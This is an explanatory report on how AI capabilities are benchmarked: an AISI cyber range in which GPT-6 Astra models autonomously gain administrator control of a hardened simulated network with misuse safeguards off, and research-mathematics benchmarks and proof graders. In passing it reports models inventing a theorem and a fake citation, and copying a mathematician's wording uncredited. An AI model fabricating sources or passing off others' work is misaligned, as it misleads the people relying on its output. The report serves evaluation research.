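AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, was meant to test whether a model could discover an attack route by itself. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report published on 1 December, describes the range in its abstract as a company network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise".

Designing, building and securing the network took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI worked with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research divisions have separate systems for managing accounts and permissions, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically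 control the others. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and each computer runs software that blocks suspicious activity. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the result in detail.

The agent started on a machine with network access and standard security tools, but no login details. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research division. To prove it had done so, it had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password, which served as the flag. AISI gave the agent only this objective and turned off internet access.

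| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Several news reports led with a time of about five hours, but that was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took almost three times as long.

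A model solved the range the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of original research in its earlier ranges.

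Zero Energy clearly separates Sol from the two Astra models, but its success rates no longer distinguish the Astra models from each other. Those two still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra's medians well under half of GPT-6 Astra's.

### How much did the models have to overcome?

A configuration error in the router let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, without first taking over any of the outward-facing computers. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test in effect began after an attacker had already got in. The models still had no login details and had to get past the internal defences. But the results can't show whether they would have got through the outer part of the network, which AISI had intended as the first obstacle.

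Several other conditions also made the attack easier than it might have been:

- No human security team or automated incident response was present to act on alerts, although the protective software on each computer was running.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well on computers that were themselves simulated.
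- The software updates dated from before September 2026.
- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse for hacking were off.

The objective was also narrow, because the agent only had to recover one administrator's password data. It didn't have to find valuable research, get it out of the network or stay hidden afterwards.

Other features may have made the attack harder. The network was small and had no real users. It also had none of the old, neglected systems that most organisations accumulate and that often give attackers a way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh suggests the network may have been more secure than many real company networks. It also ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI says is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security.

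AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. That is reasonable for the tested conditions, but not for networks that have the missing protections and a security team, where the same models might do worse. In separate tests, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are consistent if "hardened" covers different sets of defences in the two cases.

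AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network better in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Testing both should show separately whether a model can get in and what it can do once inside.

### Planted and unplanted routes

Planting a route gives the designers a good deal of control. They know that a solution exists, they can award credit for each step, and they can estimate the difficulty before testing any model. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for making that estimate. The authors of a scenario split it into steps and score each one by the human skill it requires, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. They then combine the scores:

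D = p/5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Here D is the difficulty of the whole scenario, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of its n steps, and p is a separate score for the planning the scenario requires. The exponentials give the hardest steps the most weight. Ten steps that each score 3.0 come to about 5.3 before the planning term, and adding one step of 8.0 raises this to about 8.1. The scores still depend on judgement, but outside experts can review them one step at a time.

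This method needs a list of steps, which the builders of an unplanted range don't have. They can review the defences, as AISI and the NCSC did, but they can't add up the difficulty of the steps in a route that nobody has found. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was well informed but still far off.

FrontierCyber, another Irregular test, is more evidence of the same problem. Its 226 challenges use real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular groups them by predicted difficulty.

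| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance may explain some of this, but the predicted order of Easy, Medium and Hard was evidently a poor match for these models' results, and only the Elite label was accurate for both.

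A score of zero is also hard to interpret when no route is known. If AISI had tested only Sol on Zero Energy, it could not have known whether the model lacked skill or the network had no way in. The Astra runs showed that a route existed, at least from the starting position that the router error created.

Unintended shortcuts are also harder to deal with in an unplanned range. When a range has a planted route, a reviewer can compare the agent's path with it, much as ExploitGym's judge does. In an unplanned range, the builders didn't foresee any of the successful paths, so someone has to decide whether the agent found a realistic weakness or an accident of the simulation. The router error could count as either, since real companies misconfigure routers too.

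In return for leaving out a planted route, the builders can test how well an agent searches. An agent on a planted route has to find and carry out a plan that experts already know will work. In Zero Energy, the agent had to work out which parts of a carefully defended network were worth investigating, with no guarantee that any would lead to the objective.

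## How are mathematics problems with a checkable answer written and vetted?

Designers of mathematics benchmarks usually choose problems that somebody has already solved. This avoids the uncertainty of a cyber range with no planted route, where a score of zero may only mean that there was no way in. The designers store each answer, typically a number or a formula, and a program compares the model's answer with it. The hard part is writing problems for which a matching answer is good evidence of mathematical skill.

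### From school problems to research problems

Benchmark designers have moved to harder mathematics each time models mastered the previous kind. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* begins the history with Google DeepMind's 2019 Mathematics Dataset, which has more than 100 million school-level questions. A program generated the questions, so they follow set patterns, and success on them is weak evidence that a model can reason about an unfamiliar problem.

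OpenAI's GSM8K, from 2021, has about 8,500 human-written word problems that each take two to eight steps to solve. GPT-4 scored 92% on it a little over two years later. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH the same year as GSM8K. Its 12,500 problems come from high-school competitions, and a typical computer science PhD student scores around 40%. Models scored about 5% at first, but by 2024 OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8%.

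Testers also used fresh contest papers, such as each year's AIME, because a model can't have seen problems from a contest held after its training. This dealt with contamination but not saturation. *RIEMANN-BENCH* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.5% by OpenAI's o4-mini on the 2025 AIME when it could use Python for calculations.

Another argument against contest problems is that they cover too little mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad draws on only four areas (algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory) and leaves out calculus. Its problems tend to depend on one clever insight, whereas research usually takes long chains of reasoning and specialised theory. Besides saturation, this is the main reason newer benchmarks use problems from research.

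### What makes an answer checkable?

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SOOHAK*, give a fairly easy example. A polynomial f satisfies two equations for every real number x:

f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x  and  f(f(x)) = 25x + 30

The solver has to find f(1). If f had degree two or more, with leading coefficient a, comparing the highest powers of x in the first equation would give a = 2a, which is impossible because a leading coefficient can't be zero. So f(x) = ax + b, and substituting this into the first equation gives a = 5 and b = 5. The second equation also holds, and f(1) = 10.

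A program can instantly check an answer such as 10. Answers that can take several forms, such as 1/√2 and √2/2, need a scorer that recognises the forms as equal. FrontierMath, the research-level benchmark from Epoch AI, uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Soohak uses a small language model, which receives only the stored answer and the submitted one.

The answer should also be hard to guess. The table shows the chance that one blind guess is right and the chance that at least one of ten independent guesses is right.

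| Form of the answer | One guess | Ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 1 in 4 | 94% |
| An AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| A 5-by-5 grid of single digits | 1 in 10²⁵ | practically zero |

These odds are too optimistic if the solver can easily rule out most of the possibilities. Suppose the answer can be any whole number up to about a million, but a few minutes' work shows that it must be a power of two. Only 21 candidates remain (2⁰ to 2²⁰), so a guess has almost a 5% chance of being right. A reviewer therefore has to consider what a solver could work out without doing the intended mathematics, as well as how large the answer is.

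### FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original FrontierMath problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). OpenAI paid for the work and could see most of the problems. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a script could verify, such as an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Each problem also had to be "guessproof", which Besiroglu and colleagues define as having less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly without the mathematical work. In one sample problem, the solver constructs a degree-19 polynomial with a prescribed structure.

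Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and looked for shortcuts. A second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested at launch in November 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer and takes no more than 30 seconds to run. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero. While working, the model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens, though after 660,000 it has to submit an answer in its next message.

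A model that can run Python doesn't lose points to slips in long arithmetic, and it can investigate a problem by computing small cases, as many mathematicians do. But it can also spot a pattern in those cases and use it without proving that the pattern continues.

The problems come in four tiers. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that in the original set of 350, Tiers 1 to 3 ranged from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, and Tier 4 added 50 exceptionally hard research problems. Scientific American reports that by April 2025 o4-mini could solve around 20% of the earlier questions. Glazer, the mathematician Epoch AI had hired for the project, then turned to the fourth tier.

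To complete Tier 4, Epoch AI organised a two-day meeting. Each participant was to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. Colleagues in nearby fields would then help make it resistant to the strategies models were using, and a panel of judges would assess the result. Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote one of the Tier 4 problems, describes his problem as a chain of seven conceptual steps leading to one large integer. A model got the integer right in only 1 of 11 attempts, although together the attempts covered most of the solution.

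The designers adapted problems to defeat current models, which made low early scores more likely. Those scores are therefore poor evidence of how far models were from research mathematics in general. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best score on Tier 4 was still only 13% in October 2025. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on a corrected version.

### Riemann-Bench: 25 problems, each solved again by two experts

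Riemann-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Garre and colleagues at Surge AI, has only 25 problems. Surge AI supplies training data to AI developers and helped to create GSM8K. The authors, who include mathematics professors, graduate students and olympiad medallists with PhDs, drew the problems from their own research and often needed weeks to solve them.

The checking is unusually thorough. Two experts who haven't seen the author's solution must each solve the problem and get the author's answer. They also look for ambiguity and missing information. The stored answer can be wrong only if the author and both experts make the same error or misread the question in the same way.

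Checking problems by re-solving them takes a lot of time. Garre and colleagues publish one sample problem, which involves classifying certain algebraic structures and counting how many kinds meet three conditions. An expert estimated that it would take 40 to 50 hours. If that is typical, having two people re-solve each of 25 problems would take over 2,000 hours, and doing the same for several hundred problems would take tens of thousands.

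The sample problem also shows how a well-chosen answer makes faulty reasoning easier to catch. One model replaced the theory in the question with an unrelated one, invented a theorem and a reference to support it, and arrived at 2²⁹⁹. A hurried reader might have accepted the argument, which was coherent on the surface, but the program could reject the answer without following the argument.

The paper reports that each model attempted each problem 100 times, with access to Python and web search. The best score was 6%, and Garre and colleagues concluded that research-level mathematics "remains beyond current model capabilities". Later scores for the same models cast serious doubt on that conclusion. The right-hand column gives the figures from Surge AI's public leaderboard, *Riemann-bench*, in late October 2026.

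| Model | In the paper | On the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |

Surge AI explains in a blog note that its earlier runs stopped after one hour. It then removed the limit and re-ran the models when their performance was more stable. The paper describes its agents as "unconstrained", but its low scores presumably come from those one-hour runs. The change moved GPT-5.2 from joint last in the paper to first among these six models. The reasoning settings may also have differed, since the leaderboard lists them and the paper doesn't.

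The experts spent weeks making sure that the problems were sound, but a time limit in the testing software apparently accounted for much of the result.

Newer models score higher still. GPT-5.6 Sol leads the leaderboard with 74.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.6%. With 25 problems, each one is worth four percentage points, so the gap between Sol and Astra is less than one problem, too small to show that Sol is better at mathematics.

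### Soohak: more problems, lighter checks

Soohak's designers prioritized a large problem set over exhaustive checking. They built it between August and December 2025 for a South Korean government competition to develop national AI models, and needed a test that could distinguish between models over several rounds. The main set, Challenge, has 340 graduate-level and research-related problems, and a companion set, Mini, has 702 easier ones. Challenge's 68 contributors include 38 faculty members. The project paid between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question submitted through its main system.

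Most candidate problems went through a series of filters. A problem could enter Challenge only if all the large open-weight models in a panel failed it (developers publish open-weight models for others to run). Two reviewers then compared the models' solutions with the author's and queried any disagreement, which led to corrections in 87 submissions. The project also bought 112 Challenge problems from ScienceBench, a separate collection with its own checks.

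An outside organisation checked a random sample of Son and colleagues' problems, because having independent experts re-solve every problem is often prohibitively difficult when the problems are this hard. It flagged about 5% of the sample. Some of the flags came from misunderstandings, so Son and colleagues treat 5% as an upper bound on the share of problems with serious errors. The true share could still be higher. An early estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was also about 5%, but a later audit found errors in 42% of its problems.

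Each model had three attempts at every problem, and the table gives the average share it got right.

| Model | Mini (702) | Challenge (340) | Refusal (99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.7% | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 66.1% | 13.9% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 63.1% | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 56.2% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

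The Refusal set consists of submissions that reviewers rejected for containing a contradiction, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer. A model succeeds only by explaining what is wrong with the question. This is a good use of faulty problems because researchers often can't assume that an answer exists, as a solver can on an ordinary item.

Son and colleagues read the Challenge scores as a sign that open-weight models are less reliable on unpublished mathematics. This is hard to establish because the filter removed problems that large open-weight models could solve but kept those that only the closed models could solve, which would have widened the gap even between equally good models. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 also scored far below Gemini 3 Pro, and the paper doesn't name either as a member of the panel.

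Payment may also have shaped the problems. Contributors found that models did worst when the relevant mathematics was scattered across specialist papers or behind paywalls, and that problems built from such material earned the higher fees more reliably. A model that reasons well can still fail such a problem because an obscure result was missing from its training data.

It is also unclear how much of Challenge is research mathematics. A language model that sorted the 340 problems by style labelled 77 as olympiad problems and 69 as undergraduate ones. In a separate trial, five five-person teams each had about four and a half hours to work on 79 problems from across the collection. The team of PhD-level researchers scored lower than the best undergraduate teams, who had trained for contests. Son and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the breadth of the subjects. That is plausible,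 but contest skills still helped more than research experience in the trial.

By October 2026 the paper still had no scores for newer models, which would probably do much better, judging by a similar collection from spring 2026. For that collection, described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026), 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions with known answers. After five leading models made one attempt each, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty runs by each of three of those models reduced this to 16, and three runs with two models that reason at greater length reduced it to 2.

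### Right answers from wrong arguments

The main objection to this format is that a model can get the correct answer without a correct argument. In the polynomial problem above, a solver could assume that f has the form ax + b, skip the step that rules out higher degrees, and still get 10. A teacher would take off marks for the missing step, but the program checks only the answer.

To find out how often this happens on FrontierMath, Epoch AI had 14 mathematicians read 29 records of o3-mini-high's reasoning, which OpenAI supplied (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025, *Beyond benchmark scores*). Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer. In a substantial minority of those, the model had guessed part of the way, for example by forming a correct conjecture and using it without attempting a proof, but it had solved most of them properly. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that numerical and symbolic answers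 allow such guesses despite the rule against guessable problems.

Olympiad problems gave a worse result. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders checked the reasoning behind answers to 146 problems. The final answer was correct on 117 of them, but the reasoning was sound on only about 58. In one group of 31 problems, 13 answers were correct, but none of the arguments was sound.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither gives a rate for today's models. They do show that the gap can be large and varies with the kind of problem. Benchmark designers who want to make claims about reasoning should therefore have experts read at least a sample of the successful attempts.

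The format can also underrate a model. Ho and colleagues describe an attempt that scored zero only because the model didn't add up a series of values it had already found. The mathematician who wrote the problem was still impressed.

Another objection is that most research mathematics doesn't end in a number. Mathematicians prove general statements, find useful definitions and decide which questions deserve attention. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, complains in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that technology companies favour results they can measure automatically. He argues that these companies often recast research questions to suit current systems, in ways a research mathematician might not.

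Designers defend automatic checking on the grounds that it makes large tests practical. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which concerns a related set of unsolved problems, explains that Epoch accepts only solutions a computer can verify so that nobody has to read an AI-generated proof each time. Riemann-Bench runs each model 100 times on each of 25 problems, which produces 2,500 attempts per model, far more than a few experts could read closely.

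Garre and colleagues also concede that their problems have known solutions, whereas real research questions may not. They defend the benchmark as an intermediate step, arguing that a system must solve such problems reliably before it can contribute to open research. This seems too strong, since a model could suggest a useful lemma or find a counterexample without being reliable at week-long calculations. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that a model which fails most of these problems is unlikely to do research on its own, provided that the one-hour time limit did not cause the failures.

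## How can proofs and unsolved problems be scored?

Scoring a proof means checking the whole argument, not just a final answer. Benchmark designers have used human experts, language models and proof assistants for this. Experts are slow and sometimes disagree. Language models may accept fluent but wrong arguments. A proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof, but the formal statement being proved may not match the question the mathematician meant to ask.

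### Human graders

Olympiad graders mark each solution out of 7. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had experts mark models' solutions to that year's US olympiad this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Those scores are now out of date. By July 2025 an OpenAI model had earned 35 of 42 points on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. The two contests differ, so these scores don't give an exact rate of improvement. Human graders have since moved on to research problems.

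First Proof, a project that Mohammed Abouzaid runs with other mathematicians, takes its problems from its contributors' research. Each contributor has a proof but has not published it, so the organisers know that a solution exists and that a model can't have read it. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the first ten problems, limits the test to the last stage of research, when the question and the concepts needed to state it are already fixed.

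The organisers published that first batch of problems in February 2026 and gave anyone a week to try them, but didn't formally grade the attempts. In the organisers' own trial, models confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI believed at least five of its own attempts were probably correct, though for some problems its staff had picked the best of several attempts.

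*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. The organisers ran four systems themselves, and 30 referees graded 39 anonymous solutions, with two or three referees for each. An editorial board then gave each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two counted as a pass. A proof could pass with an error in it, because a mistake required only minor revisions if the referee judged that a specialist could be trusted to fix it without further review.

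Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this count combines the results of all four systems and isn't any single system's score. The best single system got "six or seven" basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. With human grading, even a count out of ten can depend on how borderline verdicts are counted.

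The referees also described flaws that a count of passing solutions doesn't show. Solutions often explained the routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes calling it a "standard argument". Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's published proof of a related theorem, and several of the solutions borrowed his wording without citing him. The referees could still pass solutions with these flaws because they gave the most weight to correctness.

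In the third batch, referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and crediting earlier work. The organisers also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that correctness scores run from −1 to 1 and a solution counts as correct at 0.5 or above. The results came out on 14 October 2026.

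| System | Underlying model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold, cost $1,888 to run, while GPT-6 Astra cost $36. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, at an extra cost of over $900 each. MerLean also used Astra but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone.

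Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A system with probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p) on average by submitting, so it should submit only if p is above one half. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean apparently submitted all ten and got four right. If every failed proof had scored −1, Siege would have totalled 1 and MerLean −2, reversing their order in the table. The real penalties may have been milder, but a mathematician who has to read every submission would have good reason to prefer Siege.

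First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This is weak evidence of progress by itself, because the organisers had changed both the problems and the scoring, and a difference of two problems in ten could easily be due to chance.

### Language models as judges

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models, which can grade a proof in minutes, differ from experts in the grades they give. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a six-value scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

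The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues report how often each judge passed proofs that the experts had failed and, for some judges, how often it failed proofs that the experts had passed. The last two columns below show wrong verdicts per 100 proofs, calculated from those rates and the overall pass rates.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted, per 100 graded | Sound proofs rejected, per 100 graded |
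|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 12 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 24 | 2 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', only 4.5 percentage points too high, but it misjudged about 21% of the proofs. Its pass rate looks accurate only because many of those errors cancelled out. GPT-5.2 Pro misjudged about 18%, but it accepted 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

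A lenient judge also makes differences between models look smaller. Suppose experts would pass 80% of one model's proofs and 50% of another's. If Llama 4 Maverick judged both sets with the same error rates, it would pass about 93% and 86%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 7.

Whether the models graded too generously or too harshly depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded too harshly, by 0.14 and 0.15. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis let an author leave out standard steps, while the models required them.

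A second, more detailed set of instructions told the judges to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation, but it did little to help. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 with the ordinary instructions and 0.67 with the stricter ones. The experts had used only the ordinary instructions, so a judge that fully obeyed the stricter ones would probably have agreed with the experts less. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may well grade better. A benchmark designer who uses a model as a judge still has to measure its errors, preferably in each subject.

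*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) uses model judges, despite the risk, so that the test can be renewed repeatedly. Its software takes lemmas, the smaller results proved on the way to a main theorem, from papers posted in a single week. A language model adds the definitions and assumptions that each lemma needs, and filters remove any lemmas that still depend on the rest of the paper. Another model then writes a proof in one attempt, and a judge accepts or rejects it.

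The best model's acceptance rate rose from 12.3% on lemmas from August 2025 to 29.6% in February 2026 and 40.8% in April. Each time, the model judged its own proofs. Mathematicians checked 44 proofs from the first batch and confirmed 67% to 83% of those the judge had accepted, depending on the model. Peyronnet and colleagues did not have humans check the two later batches, but they expect the judges to be at least as reliable there.

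The April results show how much depends on the judge.

| Proofs written by | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | Accepted by Gemini 3.1 | Accepted by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.3% | 51.8% | 40.9% |

Each row covers one set of proofs, so judges that give it different scores can't all be right. Gemini 3.1 scores 30.8% when GPT-5.5 grades its proofs and 69.2% when it grades them itself. GPT-5.5 leads in two columns, and Gemini leads by only four lemmas in the column it graded. Peyronnet and colleagues argue that checking a proof is usually easier than writing one. This may be true, but judges that differ by 38 points on the same proofs have not shown that they can check proofs. Model judges can disagree even about short final answers, as they did on Omni-MATH-2, a corrected set of contest problems.

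Referees' reports are a good source of cases for testing judges. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes such a test, built from First Proof's second batch. The test includes only solutions on which the referees agreed, which are presumably easier to judge than those on which they disagreed.

Some scoring errors come from software faults. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three models vote on each proof. On one attempt, two models found real flaws and the third returned a software error, which the system stored as a rejection. The proof was wrong, but the record showed a unanimous rejection even though only two models had read the proof.

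### What a proof assistant leaves unchecked

A proof assistant such as Lean removes the need to trust a judge's opinion of the argument. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had tried about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs. Three is a small number, but this is what we would expect if Lean catches errors that other checks miss.

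Lean can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended, however. The Erdős–Straus conjecture shows how this can go wrong. It asks whether, for every whole number n above 2, there are three different positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For n = 7, one solution is 1/2 + 1/15 + 1/210. Nobody has proved that a solution always exists. Now suppose that someone writes the conjecture in Lean like this:

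`∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧ 4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z`

The line mistranslates the conjecture, though it looks faithful. ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, and when Lean divides one of these by another, it discards the remainder. So 4 / n is 0 for any n above 4. Choosing x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 makes every term on the right 0 as well, and the equation becomes 0 = 0. For n = 3 or 4, the left side is 1, and choosing 1, 2 and 3 gives 1 + 0 + 0. Lean would accept this as a complete proof, though it has no bearing on the conjecture. The author should have told Lean to treat the fractions as rational numbers.

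A specialist would spot this mistake quickly, but other cases are harder because the original question is ambiguous. One Erdős problem refers to the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. If that share keeps fluctuating as you count higher, the set has an upper and a lower density but no single value. An automated prover disproved the exact-density version of the problem and proved the upper-density version, while the lower-density version remains open. Erdosproblems.com now marks the problem as solved.

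A mathematician therefore still has to compare each formal statement with the original question, as SiliconANGLE (2026) observed of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Even that comparison may not show whether the problem has been solved. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which it described as part of a famous prize problem in mathematical physics. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he says that the outside assessment of this result mainly checked whether the Lean statement matched the claim in words. If Woit, a severe critic of the announcement, is right, a correct proof of a correctly formalised statement still fell short of the prize question.

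The same problem can arise on a much larger scale. The website Left to Solve invites people to run AI agents on 45,232 open problems, and news coverage credited it with 2,616 solutions. According to Number 10's critical blog post *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), many of the machine-accepted proofs addressed the wrong question, though the post gives no count.

### FrontierMath Erdős

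Announcements of solved problems are poor evidence of how often a model succeeds, because companies rarely disclose failures, costs or human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore ran a controlled test on unsolved problems. Bloom runs erdosproblems.com, which collects questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose those he considered the hardest and most interesting. Any solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He and Adamczewski split some problems into parts, which brought the test to 68 conjectures.

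Fifty of the formal statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Software produced the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. A model can succeed by proving or disproving the conjecture. A separate program then confirms that the submission settles exactly the stated conjecture, without extra assumptions, and reruns the whole proof through Lean's core checker.

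Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could write programs, use Lean and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access. Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models resolved none.

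One of the two, problem 126, concerns the primes that divide sums of pairs from a set. For example, the pairs in {1, 2, 3} have the sums 3, 4 and 5, whose prime divisors are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Turán had shown that for a set of n numbers, at least a constant times log n different primes divide the sums, and Erdős asked whether the minimum grows faster than log n. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. In problem 74, Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite networks.

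Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but the result didn't count. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and found that this disproof had cost $405. The software also showed Astra a remaining budget that was too high, which may have affected how the model paced its work.

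They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying settings. The table covers every attempt, including the fixed-budget run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

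Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures for over $220,000, or at least $44,000 each. In the fixed-budget run, the cost was roughly $10,000 per resolved conjecture. The higher figure includes spending on repeat solutions of problems 74 and 126 and on many failed attempts. Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each. The five successes are an impressive mathematical result, but 5 out of 68 is not comparable with the other models' scores of zero, because those models had only one attempt per conjecture.

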